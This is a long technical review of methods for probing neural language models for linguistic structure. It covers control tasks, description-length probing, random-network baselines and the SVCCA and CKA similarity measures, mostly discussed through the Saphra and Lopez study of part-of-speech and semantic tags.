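The large feedforward probe learned arbitrary word labels almost as well as it learned the parts of speech. On real tags, it scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered that score by a tenth of a point and removed much of its ability to memorise. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, did not help, and at a rate of 0.4 selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Training on fewer sentences did help, in line with Zhang and Bowman's result.

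Hewitt and Liang then compared layers. They added a baseline in which an untrained bidirectional LSTM reads ELMo's trained embeddings, so only the recurrent part is random. The figures are for the linear probe, and the middle column is real-tag accuracy minus selectivity.

| Vectors | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM over ELMo's embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
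| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second recurrent layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on ELMo's second layer are scarcely more accurate than probes on random recurrence, and with a feedforward probe they were slightly less accurate (97.0 against 97.1), but they are more selective than probes on either random recurrence or the first layer. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get some of their accuracy from word identity, which is easier to recover from that layer, while probes on the second layer have to rely more on something ELMo learned.

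The suggestion is reasonable, but the second layer's higher selectivity does not show that it represents part of speech better. From the first layer to the second, accuracy fell by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on arbitrary tags. The whole gain in selectivity comes from the second layer encoding the current word's identity less accurately. A layer that lost information about word identity without encoding grammar any better could show a similar gain, as long as tagging accuracy did not fall much.

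In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) later exposed a related weakness. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe itself can learn a control task. If that were strictly true, the vectors would hardly affect how well a probe learns one. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this on GPT-2, a transformer language model, and on a copy of it with random weights. They used linear and feedforward probes and their own method, which trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that leads GPT-2 itself to output the tag.

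| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, arbitrary tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Feedforward probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

The feedforward probe's accuracy on arbitrary tags fell from 69.58 to 45.71 when the network's weights were random, so accuracy on the control task depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. The two checks can contradict each other. The trained prefix is the worst of the three methods by selectivity, at 19.80 points, but the best on the random network, where it barely improves on always guessing the most common tag (12.58 percent) and so seems to learn little by itself.

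This is evidence against treating selectivity as a measure of the probe alone. It is a weaker objection to Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers, which relies on the same probe memorising words more easily from some layers than from others.

The random GPT-2 also scored far lower than Zhang and Bowman's random LSTM, at 47.89 percent against 93.7. The two studies used different architectures and labelled texts, and Li and colleagues also trained their probes for a single pass and left out the embedding layer. A baseline evidently has to use the same architecture, probe and labels as the trained model, so one study's baseline cannot replace another's.

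### Counting the cost of learning the labels

Zhang and Bowman reduced the amount of labelled text by hand, and Hewitt and Liang reduced the size of the probe. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, combined both restrictions in a single score. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for a text, but only the sender has the tags $y_1,\dots,y_n$. The score is the number of bits the sender must transmit for the receiver to recover every tag. If the vectors make the tags easy to predict, a few bits are enough.

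In the version that Voita and Titov call the online code, sender and receiver agree on a type of probe and a way of training it, and the sender transmits the tags in blocks. The first block, up to position $t_1$, goes out with no prediction at all, which costs $\log_2 K$ bits per tag when there are $K$ tags. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on until the last of the $S$ blocks:

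$$
L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)
$$

Here $\theta_i$ denotes the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. Encoding a tag takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigns to that tag. This number is close to zero when the probe confidently predicts the correct tag, and it grows as $p$ falls.

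In a hypothetical example, a probe tags 16 words with four possible tags, in blocks that end at words 4, 8 and 16. The first block takes $4\times 2=8$ bits for any layer. On layer A, the probe gives each correct tag a probability of 0.5 after four examples and 0.9 after eight. The second block then takes $4\times 1=4$ bits and the third $8\times 0.152\approx 1.2$, for a total of about 13.2. On layer B, the probability is still 0.25 after four examples, no better than chance, and reaches 0.5 after eight. Each block therefore takes 8 bits, for a total of 24. With thousands more examples, both probes might reach the same accuracy, but the code for layer B would still be longer because its probe learned more slowly.

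Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a large feedforward probe, using Hewitt and Liang's two kinds of labels. Lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, arbitrary tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, arbitrary tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First recurrent | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second recurrent | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

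On the embeddings, the probe is more accurate with arbitrary tags than with real ones, because a word's real tag sometimes depends on context and its arbitrary tag never does. But the arbitrary tags had a code length of 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones, since the probe had to learn the arbitrary tags word by word. Voita and Titov also tried a second code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and prunes the units it doesn't need. On the first recurrent layer, the pruned probe kept hidden layers of 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the arbitrary ones.

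Code length was also steadier than accuracy. The first recurrent layer had the higher accuracy with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31), and the second did with another (97.48 against 97.38), but the first layer had the shorter code under every seed. Selectivity had favoured the second layer. This conflict comes from subtracting the control result, since the gap between the code lengths for arbitrary and real tags is also larger on the second layer. Which of ELMo's two layers "better represents" part of speech therefore depends on whether we want the real tags to be easy to learn, or easy to learn compared with arbitrary ones.

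Training helps by this measure too, though perhaps less than Voita and Titov imply. On another corpus, they compared ELMo with a copy whose weights above the embeddings were random. Encoding the real tags took 462,000 bits from the embeddings, 294,000 from the random first layer and 192,000 from the trained one, with accuracies of 91.3, 95.7 and 97.8 percent. Voita and Titov say that context helps the random network at most half as much as the trained one, which is true of their compression ratios. In bits, however, the random layer saves 168,000 over the embeddings and the trained layer saves 270,000, so the random layer achieves over 60 percent of the trained layer's saving.

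### The argument that a perfect probe measures only the text

All these corrections assume that a probe can be too powerful. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued that this assumption is mistaken, and that if we take the usual aim of probing literally, we know the answer before the experiment starts. They wrote about BERT, a transformer that processes a whole sentence at once. For a left-to-right model, "the text" below means the words read so far.

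1. Probing is meant to measure how much a vector $R$ reveals about a tag $T$. The natural measure is mutual information, $I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$, where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know the vector.
2. A probe's average loss on new text cannot fall below $H(T\mid R)$. Each probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the most accurate probe gives the best bound, however complex it is.
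3. The network computes $R$ from the text $S$. Processing can lose information about the tag but never add any, so $I(T;R)\le I(T;S)$.
4. No two texts produce exactly the same vector. In principle, then, some function recovers the text from the vector, and nothing has been lost: $I(T;R)\ge I(T;S)$.

It follows that $I(T;R)=I(T;S)$, meaning the vector contains exactly as much information about the tag as the text does. An ideal probe would give the same result for every layer and every network that satisfies premise 4, including networks with random weights. That result would measure how far English words determine their tags.

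Zhang and Bowman's table fits this prediction fairly well. As the labels increase from 1 percent to 100 percent, the forward language model's lead over the untrained LSTM shrinks from 18.8 points to 1.7. As before, the two models' different access to right-hand context complicates the comparison. With unlimited labels and an unlimited probe, two networks that receive the same words should get the same score.

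Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. They argued that arbitrary tags remove the ambiguity that makes real tagging interesting, and that the best possible solution is a lookup table with no learned parameters. They also argued that choosing probes for selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, although speakers have to memorise many words too.

Premise 4 is the easiest to question on technical grounds. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, and an LSTM whose forget gates stay near zero can shrink the trace of an early word until rounding erases it. Pimentel and colleagues set rounding aside. But even if premise 4 holds, premise 1 ignores how easily the information can be extracted, which is what most researchers want to know. By the standard of mutual information, the raw text is as good a representation as any layer of any network, even though obtaining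 it requires no language model. Ease of extraction matters to a component like the softmax layer in the Edinburgh model because it multiplies $h^2_t$ by one matrix and cannot run an arbitrary decoding procedure on it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this reply and credit an earlier version of it to Saphra and Lopez, who argued that a simple probe is useful because it may reveal how the information is structured. But they object that researchers had not properly defined ease of extraction. The number of layers in a probe is a poor measure, for instance, because a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is wide enough. Voita and Titov's code length is one attempt to define ease of extraction, based on how hard the labels are to learn.

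An experiment by Pimentel and colleagues shows why a definition is needed. In eleven languages, they trained deep feedforward probes on a multilingual version of BERT and on fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about the tag was 3.61 bits before seeing any vector. It fell to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages, the probe on BERT did no better than the probe on fastText, or did worse. In Turkish, it left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, against 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT cannot do worse, since a vector that determines the whole sentence also determines the word. In practice, the probe could not extract from BERT all the information it could extract from fastText. Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that most words are so unambiguous that part of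 speech may be a poor test of what a network encodes about syntax, a concern that applies to every study discussed here.

### Random networks in recent interpretability research

The same problem has appeared in newer methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar exercise using a BERT with random weights. A simple probe used the model's vectors for sentences from 300 film reviews to predict whether the sentiment was positive or negative, with better-than-trivial accuracy.

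Statistical corrections remove the weakest false findings. Scores that are well above chance but no higher than a random network's are harder to rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes using the random network as the null hypothesis, so that a probing result counts only if it exceeds the result of the same analysis on that network. For probes, this test eliminated some false discoveries and made many effects much smaller. Partially trained checkpoints can also serve as the null hypothesis, which would suit a study like Saphra and Lopez's that saves the model after every epoch.

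In some recent experiments, probes score about as well on an untrained network as on a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) used linear probes to look for chemical properties in a network that designs molecules. The probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and the probes for molecular size and weight scored slightly higher on the untrained copy. The architecture and input format made these properties decodable before any training.

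*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) reports more mixed results. It trains transformers to compute properties of permutations, then uses linear probes to predict other properties not used in training. The probes explained an average of 21.5 percent of the variance on untrained transformers, 20.7 percent on transformers trained on one property, and 30.8 percent on those trained on eight. Without the untrained baseline, the 20.7 percent would seem to show that training on one property had taught the transformers something general.

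Sparse autoencoders have a similar difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. Another language model then described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially in the larger models.

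In trained models, the features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while in random models they tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth. Single-word features are nearly enough for part-of-speech tagging, since word lookup scores 89.9 percent. A probe that finds parts of speech among a sparse autoencoder's features may therefore do little more than look up words.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same problem affects tests based on intervention. These tests learn a map between a network's vectors and the variables of a proposed algorithm, then swap parts of the vectors between inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, almost any network can be matched to almost any algorithm. The proof assumes, among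 other things, that different inputs lead to different vectors, much like premise 4 above. With flexible maps, they matched randomly initialised language models perfectly to an algorithm for a task that those models could not perform. As training went on, however, simpler maps became sufficient. The tagging experiments show the same pattern, since training changes how easily a classifier can find the information much more than whether it can find it at all.

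Researchers now build such controls into some studies. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) attributes to pretraining only the performance gap between a frozen pretrained model and a randomly initialized one with the same architecture, and gives both the same trainable parts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task to a case where the likely shortcut is a vector's position in a chain of reasoning rather than a word's identity. One control assigns the same random label to every vector at a given position. Another tests whether the probe can distinguish successful from unsuccessful vectors at the same position, and all 50 main probes passed this test.

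Choosing a control requires guessing which shortcut the probe might use. For part of speech, the obvious shortcut is word identity, which Hewitt and Liang's labels are designed to expose. Article identity would need a different control, because the label stays the same across thousands of words and a probe could memorise which names and rare terms belong to which article. For comparisons with a separately trained tagger, Saphra and Lopez used a tagger trained on shuffled labels as the control.

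## Comparing the language model with a separately trained tagger

The Edinburgh study's main method compares the language model with the separately trained one-layer taggers of equations (5) to (7). Its premise is that a layer encoding a category will resemble the matching layer of a tagger for that category. In the 2018 preprint, Saphra and Lopez explained that they expected this because they assumed a language model contains the equivalent of several tag predictors.

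The researchers compared embeddings with embeddings and recurrent layers with recurrent layers because comparing probe results across the two types of layer could be misleading. A language model's embeddings are input for an LSTM layer, so an embedding could hold a word's tag in a form that only an LSTM with some context can interpret. A feedforward probe would then fail on the embedding and succeed on the recurrent layer, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the tag depends heavily on context.

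The premise is that if the language model encodes a category, it will be similar to a tagger trained on that category. The study relies on the converse, that a high similarity score means the language model encodes the category. That inference is less secure, because both networks read the same words and may be similar for that reason alone.

### From two sets of vectors to one score

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, developed the similarity measure mainly for networks that classify images. They describe each unit (one entry of a layer's vector) by the list of values it takes over a whole dataset. A layer is then the space of all weighted sums of those lists. For a language model and a tagger, the method has four steps:

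1. Run both models over the same $N$ words. Stack the vectors from one layer of the language model as the rows of a matrix $A$, and those from the tagger's layer as the rows of $B$. Subtract each column's mean. In the Edinburgh study $N$ was about 191,000, and each layer of the language model had 200 units.
2. Apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to each matrix. This finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the vectors vary along them, with the variance along direction $i$ proportional to the squared singular value $\sigma_i^2$. Keep the fewest directions that hold 99 percent of the variance, and call the reduced matrices $A'$ and $B'$:

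$$
\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2} \ge 0.99
$$

3. Apply canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Find the weighted sum of the columns of $A'$ and the weighted sum of the columns of $B'$ that correlate most strongly. Then find the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continue until the smaller matrix has no directions left:

$$
\rho_1 = \max_{w,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(A'w,\, B'v)
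$$

4. Average the correlations, where $k_A$ and $k_B$ are the numbers of directions kept:

$$
\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(k_A,k_B)}\sum_i \rho_i
$$

Saphra and Lopez do not say how they combined the correlations. They presumably used the plain mean, which is the final score in the original method. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also gives the mean as the score for SVCCA.

We can also compute all the correlations in step 3 at once, as the singular values of $C_{AA}^{-1/2}\,C_{AB}\,C_{BB}^{-1/2}$. $C_{AA}$ and $C_{BB}$ are the covariance matrices of the two reduced layers, and $C_{AB}$ contains the covariances between them. The outer factors rescale every direction to the same variance, so the result does not depend on each direction's original variance.

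There is a good argument for ignoring size in this way. Unit 7 of the tagger has no special relation to unit 7 of the language model, so the comparison has to allow some remixing of units. The next layer also multiplies the vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$, so replacing $h$ with $Mh$ and $W$ with $WM^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $M$, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. A measure that treats $h$ and $Mh$ as identical therefore ignores a difference that doesn't affect the output.

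The SVD comes first because CCA alone would count every direction equally, including those that contain only faint noise. When Raghu and colleagues restricted a 512-unit layer of an image classifier to the 25 directions that SVCCA ranked highest, the network kept almost all of its accuracy without retraining. They concluded that many low-variance directions are mainly noise.

### A two-unit example

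Suppose layer $A$ has two units, one carrying a signal $s$ and the other random noise. Layer $B$ also has two units, one carrying the same signal and the other a different noise. The signal and the two noises are independent, and each has a variance of 1. CCA first pairs the signal in $A$ with the signal in $B$, which gives a correlation of 1. It then pairs the two noises, which have a correlation of 0. The score is the mean of the two correlations, 0.5.

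If we multiply the signal in $A$ by 0.2, its variance drops to 0.04, and the noise accounts for $1/1.04$, or 96.2 percent, of the layer's variance. This is less than 99 percent, so SVCCA keeps both directions. CCA then rescales them, the correlations are again 1 and 0, and the score is still 0.5.

If we multiply the original signal by 0.1, its variance becomes 0.01 and the noise accounts for $1/1.01$, or 99.01 percent, of the variance in $A$. The noise direction alone is enough to reach the threshold, so SVCCA discards the signal. Only noise unrelated to $B$ is left in $A$, and the score is 0. If we instead multiply the noise in $A$ by 0.1 and leave the signal unchanged, SVCCA discards the noise and the score rises to 1.

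A direction therefore counts fully or not at all, depending on which side of the cutoff it falls. In a layer with 200 units, one direction makes little difference, but many can cross the cutoff as training changes the layer.

The outcome also depends on whether SVCCA squares the singular values before adding them up, which Raghu and colleagues left unclear. Their main text refers to 99 percent of the variance, which implies squaring, but the formula in their appendix adds the singular values unsquared. By that formula, when the signal is at 0.1, the noise in the last example holds $1/1.1$, or 91 percent, of the total. SVCCA would therefore keep the signal, and the score would stay at 0.5 until the signal shrank to about 0.01.

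### The ceiling and the floor

In theory the score runs from 0 to 1, but two separately trained networks are unlikely to reach either end. To set an upper reference point, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model with the same architecture and data but different initial weights, then compared the first model at each epoch with the finished second model. The score rose during training to a maximum of about 0.64, and they did not expect any tagger to exceed it.

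A mean of 0.64 could arise if all the correlations were close to 0.64, or if 64 percent of them were 1 and the rest 0. A tagger could also score higher than 0.64, because the mean covers only as many directions as the smaller reduced layer has. This might happen if the tagger's vectors varied in just a few directions and the language model happened to contain all of them. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the premise, since even two networks trained for the same job on the same 227 million words were far from identical by this measure.

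As a lower reference point, they also trained each kind of tagger on random labels, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones, so it could only memorise them. On test text, the randomly labelled tagger for coarse parts of speech was right 21 percent of the time, and the one for topics 5 percent. The layers of these taggers still had clearly nonzero similarity to the language model's, and Saphra describes this baseline as high in her thesis.

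Word identity can explain much of the correlation between the two networks. "The" makes up a large share of English text. If both networks give it a distinctive vector, then some weighted sum of units in each layer will be high at "the" and low elsewhere, and CCA will find that pair of sums. This can happen even if neither network has learned that "the" is a determiner. The same applies to "of", "and" and the comma. In the recurrent layers, traces of the preceding words can produce correlations in the same way.

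The useful measure is therefore the gap between a real tagger's score and the score of its shuffled version. Using a separate shuffled score as the floor for each label set also helps account for differences in the number of labels, since a tagger for 100 articles may arrange its vectors differently from a tagger for 17 parts of speech. A real tagger can still score below this floor, as the topic tagger did in the language model's recurrent layers.

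### Savings in labels and time

SVCCA compares two sets of vectors, so the text used for the comparison needs no labels. This was useful because no single corpus had every kind of label, and the human-annotated part-of-speech tags and the semantic tags came from a different corpus, the Groningen Meaning Bank. Saphra and Lopez trained each tagger on a corpus that had its labels, then compared all the taggers with the language model on the same 191,000 words of Wikipedia.

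The drawback is that some taggers were run on text unlike their training data. Repeating the comparison for those taggers on text from the Groningen Meaning Bank gave generally higher scores, but the curves over training had similar shapes. Differences between taggers trained on different corpora are therefore harder to interpret than changes in one tagger's score.

SVCCA is also faster for studying a model during training. Researchers must train a new diagnostic classifier for every layer at every epoch, or 150 classifiers per label set for three layers and 50 epochs. With SVCCA, they can use one tagger throughout the language model's training. Saphra and Lopez report that their SVCCA experiments took hours and their diagnostic classifiers took days. Some of this gap was avoidable, because they included the time spent running the language model each time the classifier processed a word,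 and a researcher can instead store the vectors once and reuse them.

They also preferred SVCCA because its scores changed more over training than the classifiers' accuracies did. This greater sensitivity helps only if the score responds to the category being studied, and several studies give reasons to doubt that it always does.

### Sample size

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if a layer has at least as many units as there are data points, any similarity measure that ignores invertible linear transformations gives the same result whatever the layer contains. With 200 words and 200 units, for example, some weighted sum of the units can usually reproduce any list of 200 numbers, so CCA would find perfect correlations between two layers of pure noise.

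This objection has little force against the Edinburgh study, which had about 955 words per unit. For two unrelated layers with $p$ units each, and $N$ much larger than $p$, random-matrix theory gives an average canonical correlation by chance of roughly

$$
0.85\sqrt{p/N}
$$

For 200 units and 191,000 independent data points, the chance level is about 0.03. With 2,000 data points, it would be about 0.27. Neighbouring words in a text are not independent, so the true chance level is probably somewhat higher than 0.03, but sampling error alone is unlikely to account for the shuffled taggers' scores.

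### Scale and equal weights

Kornblith and colleagues' second objection is that CCA discards the size of a direction, even though size matters. More data does not address this. They showed that image networks trained from different starting points develop similar large directions. Yet CCA gives two networks that match only in their large directions the same score as two that match only in their small ones. SVCCA removes the smallest directions but treats the rest as equally important.

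Scale also affects learning. In the simplest linear case, gradient descent progresses fastest along the directions in which the input varies most, so scale is particularly relevant when studying the order in which a network learns. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) repeats a related argument about batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales a layer's units. This operation is an invertible linear transformation, but it changes how a network behaves, so it is not obvious that a similarity measure should ignore it.

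Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, had already objected to the plain mean. In image networks and LSTM language models, they found that many canonical correlations with the final network kept changing long after accuracy had levelled off. Directions that settled early stayed stable while the others kept drifting, and Morcos et al. concluded that the drifting ones were probably noise. The mean weights both kinds equally, so it tends to underestimate what two networks share. In a test on artificial 200-unit layers with a known number of shared directions, SVCCA did better than plain CCA but still underestimated the similarity when most directions were noise.

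They proposed weighting each correlation by how much of the original layer its direction accounts for:

$$
\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|
$$

Here $z_j$ is the list of values of unit $j$ over the dataset, and $h_i$ is the list of values along the $i$th canonical direction, scaled to length 1. Kornblith and colleagues proposed a different measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which in its linear form is

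$$
\mathrm{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert B^{\top}A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^{\top}A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^{\top}B\rVert_F}
$$

$\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA also compares directions in the two layers, but it weights each comparison by the variance along both directions.

The three measures give substantially different results on the two-unit example. In the table, only the signal's size in layer $A$ varies, and the projection weights come from $A$.

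| Size of signal in $A$ | Share of $A$'s variance | SVCCA | Projection-weighted CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 3.8% | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

If the projection weights came from layer $B$ instead, the weighted score would be 0.50 in every row, because the signal is still half of what $B$ contains. The measured similarity between a tagger and a language model can therefore depend on which of the two supplies the weights.

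Which of these scores is most suitable depends on how the next layer uses a small signal. CKA hardly registers such a signal, even though the network may depend on it completely if the next layer amplifies it. SVCCA gives the signal too much weight if the next layer ignores it. CKA is now more popular, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks. However, it has a bias, which the 2024 paper proposes to correct.

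Equal weighting is a particular problem for taggers. A softmax over 17 tags depends only on the differences between 17 scores, so at most 16 directions in the tagger's recurrent layer can affect the tag it predicts at that word, though other directions may carry information forward for later words. Suppose the SVD keeps 200 of the tagger's directions, and the language model shares only those 16. The score is $16/200 = 0.08$. If instead almost all of the tagger's variance lies in the 16 tag directions, SVCCA drops the others, and the same overlap gives a score of 1.

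The second case is plausible. Kornblith and colleagues trained image networks with different initial weights to distinguish ten classes, and found that the networks shared about ten directions in their last hidden layer. But the Edinburgh score does not show which case applies, so a rise might mean either that the language model has come to represent parts of speech or that it has become more similar to the tagger in directions that do not affect the predicted tag. The shuffled taggers help to separate these two explanations, as long as their vectors are spread over a similar number of directions.

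### Similar networks with different vectors

A good similarity measure should at least recognise the same layer in two networks that differ only in their initial weights. Kornblith and colleagues tested this with ten image networks of ten layers each, trained on the same small photographs. For every layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer of another was the one in the same position. Linear CKA was right 99.3 percent of the time. SVCCA scored 9.9 percent with the mean correlation and 15.1 percent with the mean squared correlation, and projection weighting scored 11.1 percent, all close to what guessing would achieve.

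That is a serious failure, but it may not extend to the Edinburgh model. When they repeated the test on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did clearly better than chance, and a version of CCA was among the best. The recurrent layers of the Edinburgh language model also have equal widths. Saphra and Lopez also report a result that resembles a small version of the same test. Different layers of one language model were less similar to each other than each was to the same layer of the second, differently initialised model. This was not an easy test to pass, because one layer in a network is computed from another.

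Research on recurrent networks also gives some indirect support for using SVCCA. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared many recurrent networks on three tasks using SVCCA and CKA, and the networks grouped by architecture under both measures. SVCCA therefore detects real differences between recurrent networks, and its broad pattern agrees with CKA's. But the result also implies that an LSTM language model and an LSTM tagger are similar partly because both are LSTMs. The shuffled taggers have the same architecture as the real ones, so they should control for this.

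To study the effect of random labels directly, Morcos and colleagues trained five image networks on real labels and five on a fixed random reassignment of them. In the early layers, all ten networks were about equally similar to one another. In later layers, the real-label networks were more similar to each other than the random-label networks were. The random-label networks resembled each other no more than they resembled the real-label ones, although they had all learned the same random labels.

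This gives some support to using shuffled taggers as a control for the recurrent layers, because networks that learned real regularities ended up more similar there. It is also a reason for caution about the embeddings, where two networks may look alike whatever they were trained to predict. It also suggests that networks can memorise in many different ways, so a floor based on one shuffled tagger might change if the tagger were retrained.

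Another result from the same paper weakens the inference from a low score. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 image networks with the same architecture and data but various learning rates. The networks fell into five groups that corresponded to their learning rates, and one group was very unlike the others even though many of the networks reached similar accuracy. A low score can therefore reflect differences in how networks were trained rather than in what they can do.

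Second, networks that were more similar to one another were more accurate. In an experiment with networks of different widths, the correlation between test accuracy and CCA distance (the opposite of similarity) was −0.96. A tagger that has learned its task badly may therefore resemble the language model less, even if the language model represents the category well. The topic tagger correctly identified the article containing the next word only 36 percent of the time. Comparing it with a shuffled version cannot show how similar a better topic tagger would have been.

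### Saphra's later assessment

In comments she added to the study in her thesis, Saphra acknowledged that the method relies on two modules of the same type, position and function having linearly similar vectors, which no theory guarantees. She argued that they do in practice, and that this makes the method better justified than a linear probe, which assumes without such evidence that a layer stores a category in linear form.

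The evidence she cites is mostly about networks trained for the same task. For example, she describes a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2020) in which recurrent networks and transformers had similar vectors by SVCCA, and networks of the same family were even more similar. Measures that matched individual units did not detect the similarity between families. This supports comparing linear combinations of units, as SVCCA does. It does not establish the premise for a language model and a tagger, which are trained for different tasks and would share at most one component of their work.

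Researchers had criticised diagnostic classifiers because a classifier's accuracy often doesn't track the underlying model's performance. Saphra wrote that the comparison with a tagger also needed checking against performance, since nobody had yet shown whether language models that resemble a tagger more closely predict words better, or whether any such relation would hold for topic as well as for part of speech.

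## Part-of-speech tags as a stand-in for syntax

The result of testing a layer depends on the labels researchers choose, whatever the method. Saphra and Lopez used part-of-speech tags to test for syntax. A word's part of speech limits the grammatical roles it can play, but syntax also covers how words group into phrases and which word depends on which, and tags don't determine most of that.

### The labels and where they came from

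The coarse labels are the 17 tags of Universal Dependencies, a scheme for annotating many languages in the same way. The software library spaCy assigned them to the Wikipedia text. The fine labels are 36 Penn Treebank tags on text from the Groningen Meaning Bank, a corpus of news reports, country descriptions, fables and other freely available writing.

The Penn tags are usually more detailed than the universal tags. For example, they split nouns by number and verbs by tense. But they give prepositions and conjunctions such as "because" the same tag (IN), while the universal scheme separates them, so a tagger trained on Penn tags is not just learning a more detailed version of the universal set.

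Bjerva, Plank and Bos (2016) proposed the semantic tags in *Semantic Tagging with Deep Residual Networks* to separate words by meaning. The Penn scheme labels "every", "no" and "some" as determiners, although "no" expresses negation and the other two express different quantities. Saphra and Lopez used these tags at two levels, 13 coarse and 66 fine, with an extra tag for unknown cases.

The semantic tags overlap with parts of speech more than their name suggests. The rule-based program that produced them for the Groningen corpus used part-of-speech tags as part of its input. In the sentence "These cats live in that house", the coarse semantic tags match the coarse parts of speech one to one: both determiners are tagged as demonstratives, both nouns as entities, the verb as an event and the preposition as an attribute. A model that encodes only parts of speech could therefore appear to encode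 a good deal of meaning.

Researchers call automatic labels "silver", as opposed to the "gold" labels that people assign. A tagger trained on silver labels partly learns to reproduce another tagger's output, including its mistakes, so the 93 percent accuracy on coarse tags is a rate of agreement with spaCy. Suppose spaCy tags 97 percent of words correctly. The new tagger's true accuracy could then be as low as 90 percent, if it copies every spaCy error and is wrong wherever the two disagree, or as high as 96 percent, if it corrects every spaCy error.

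The probes of Belinkov and colleagues scored higher on silver (automatic) tags than on gold ones, but this may not be because silver tags are easier to learn. For German, the probes had 4 million words of silver-tagged training text and only 0.9 million of gold.

The Penn tags in the Groningen corpus are only partly human-annotated, although Saphra and Lopez describe them as human-annotated. Basile, Bos and colleagues, in *Developing a large semantically annotated corpus*, call the method "human-aided machine annotation". A program trained on the Penn Treebank tags the text, and then experts and players of an online game correct individual decisions. Evang (2014), in *Groningen Meaning Bank 2.2.0*, counted 142,429 of these contributions across 10,000 documents, including some about word boundaries, word senses and other matters. Bjerva and colleagues put the corpus at 1.4 million words, so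 people can have directly corrected at most about a tenth of the part-of-speech tags.

Gold labels contain errors too. *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%* lists some from the Penn Treebank, including "newsweekly" in "the largest newsweekly", which is tagged as an adverb, presumably because it ends in "-ly".

### The word just read and the word to come

The table gives the percent accuracy of each separately trained tagger on test text of the same kind as its training text. The shuffled figures are for taggers trained on randomly reassigned labels.

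| Labels | Current tag | Next tag | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse (17) | 93 | 50 | 21 |
| Part of speech, Penn (36) | 95 | 51 | 14 |
| Semantic, coarse (14) | 91 | 55 | 22 |
| Semantic, fine (67) | 88 | 50 | 17 |

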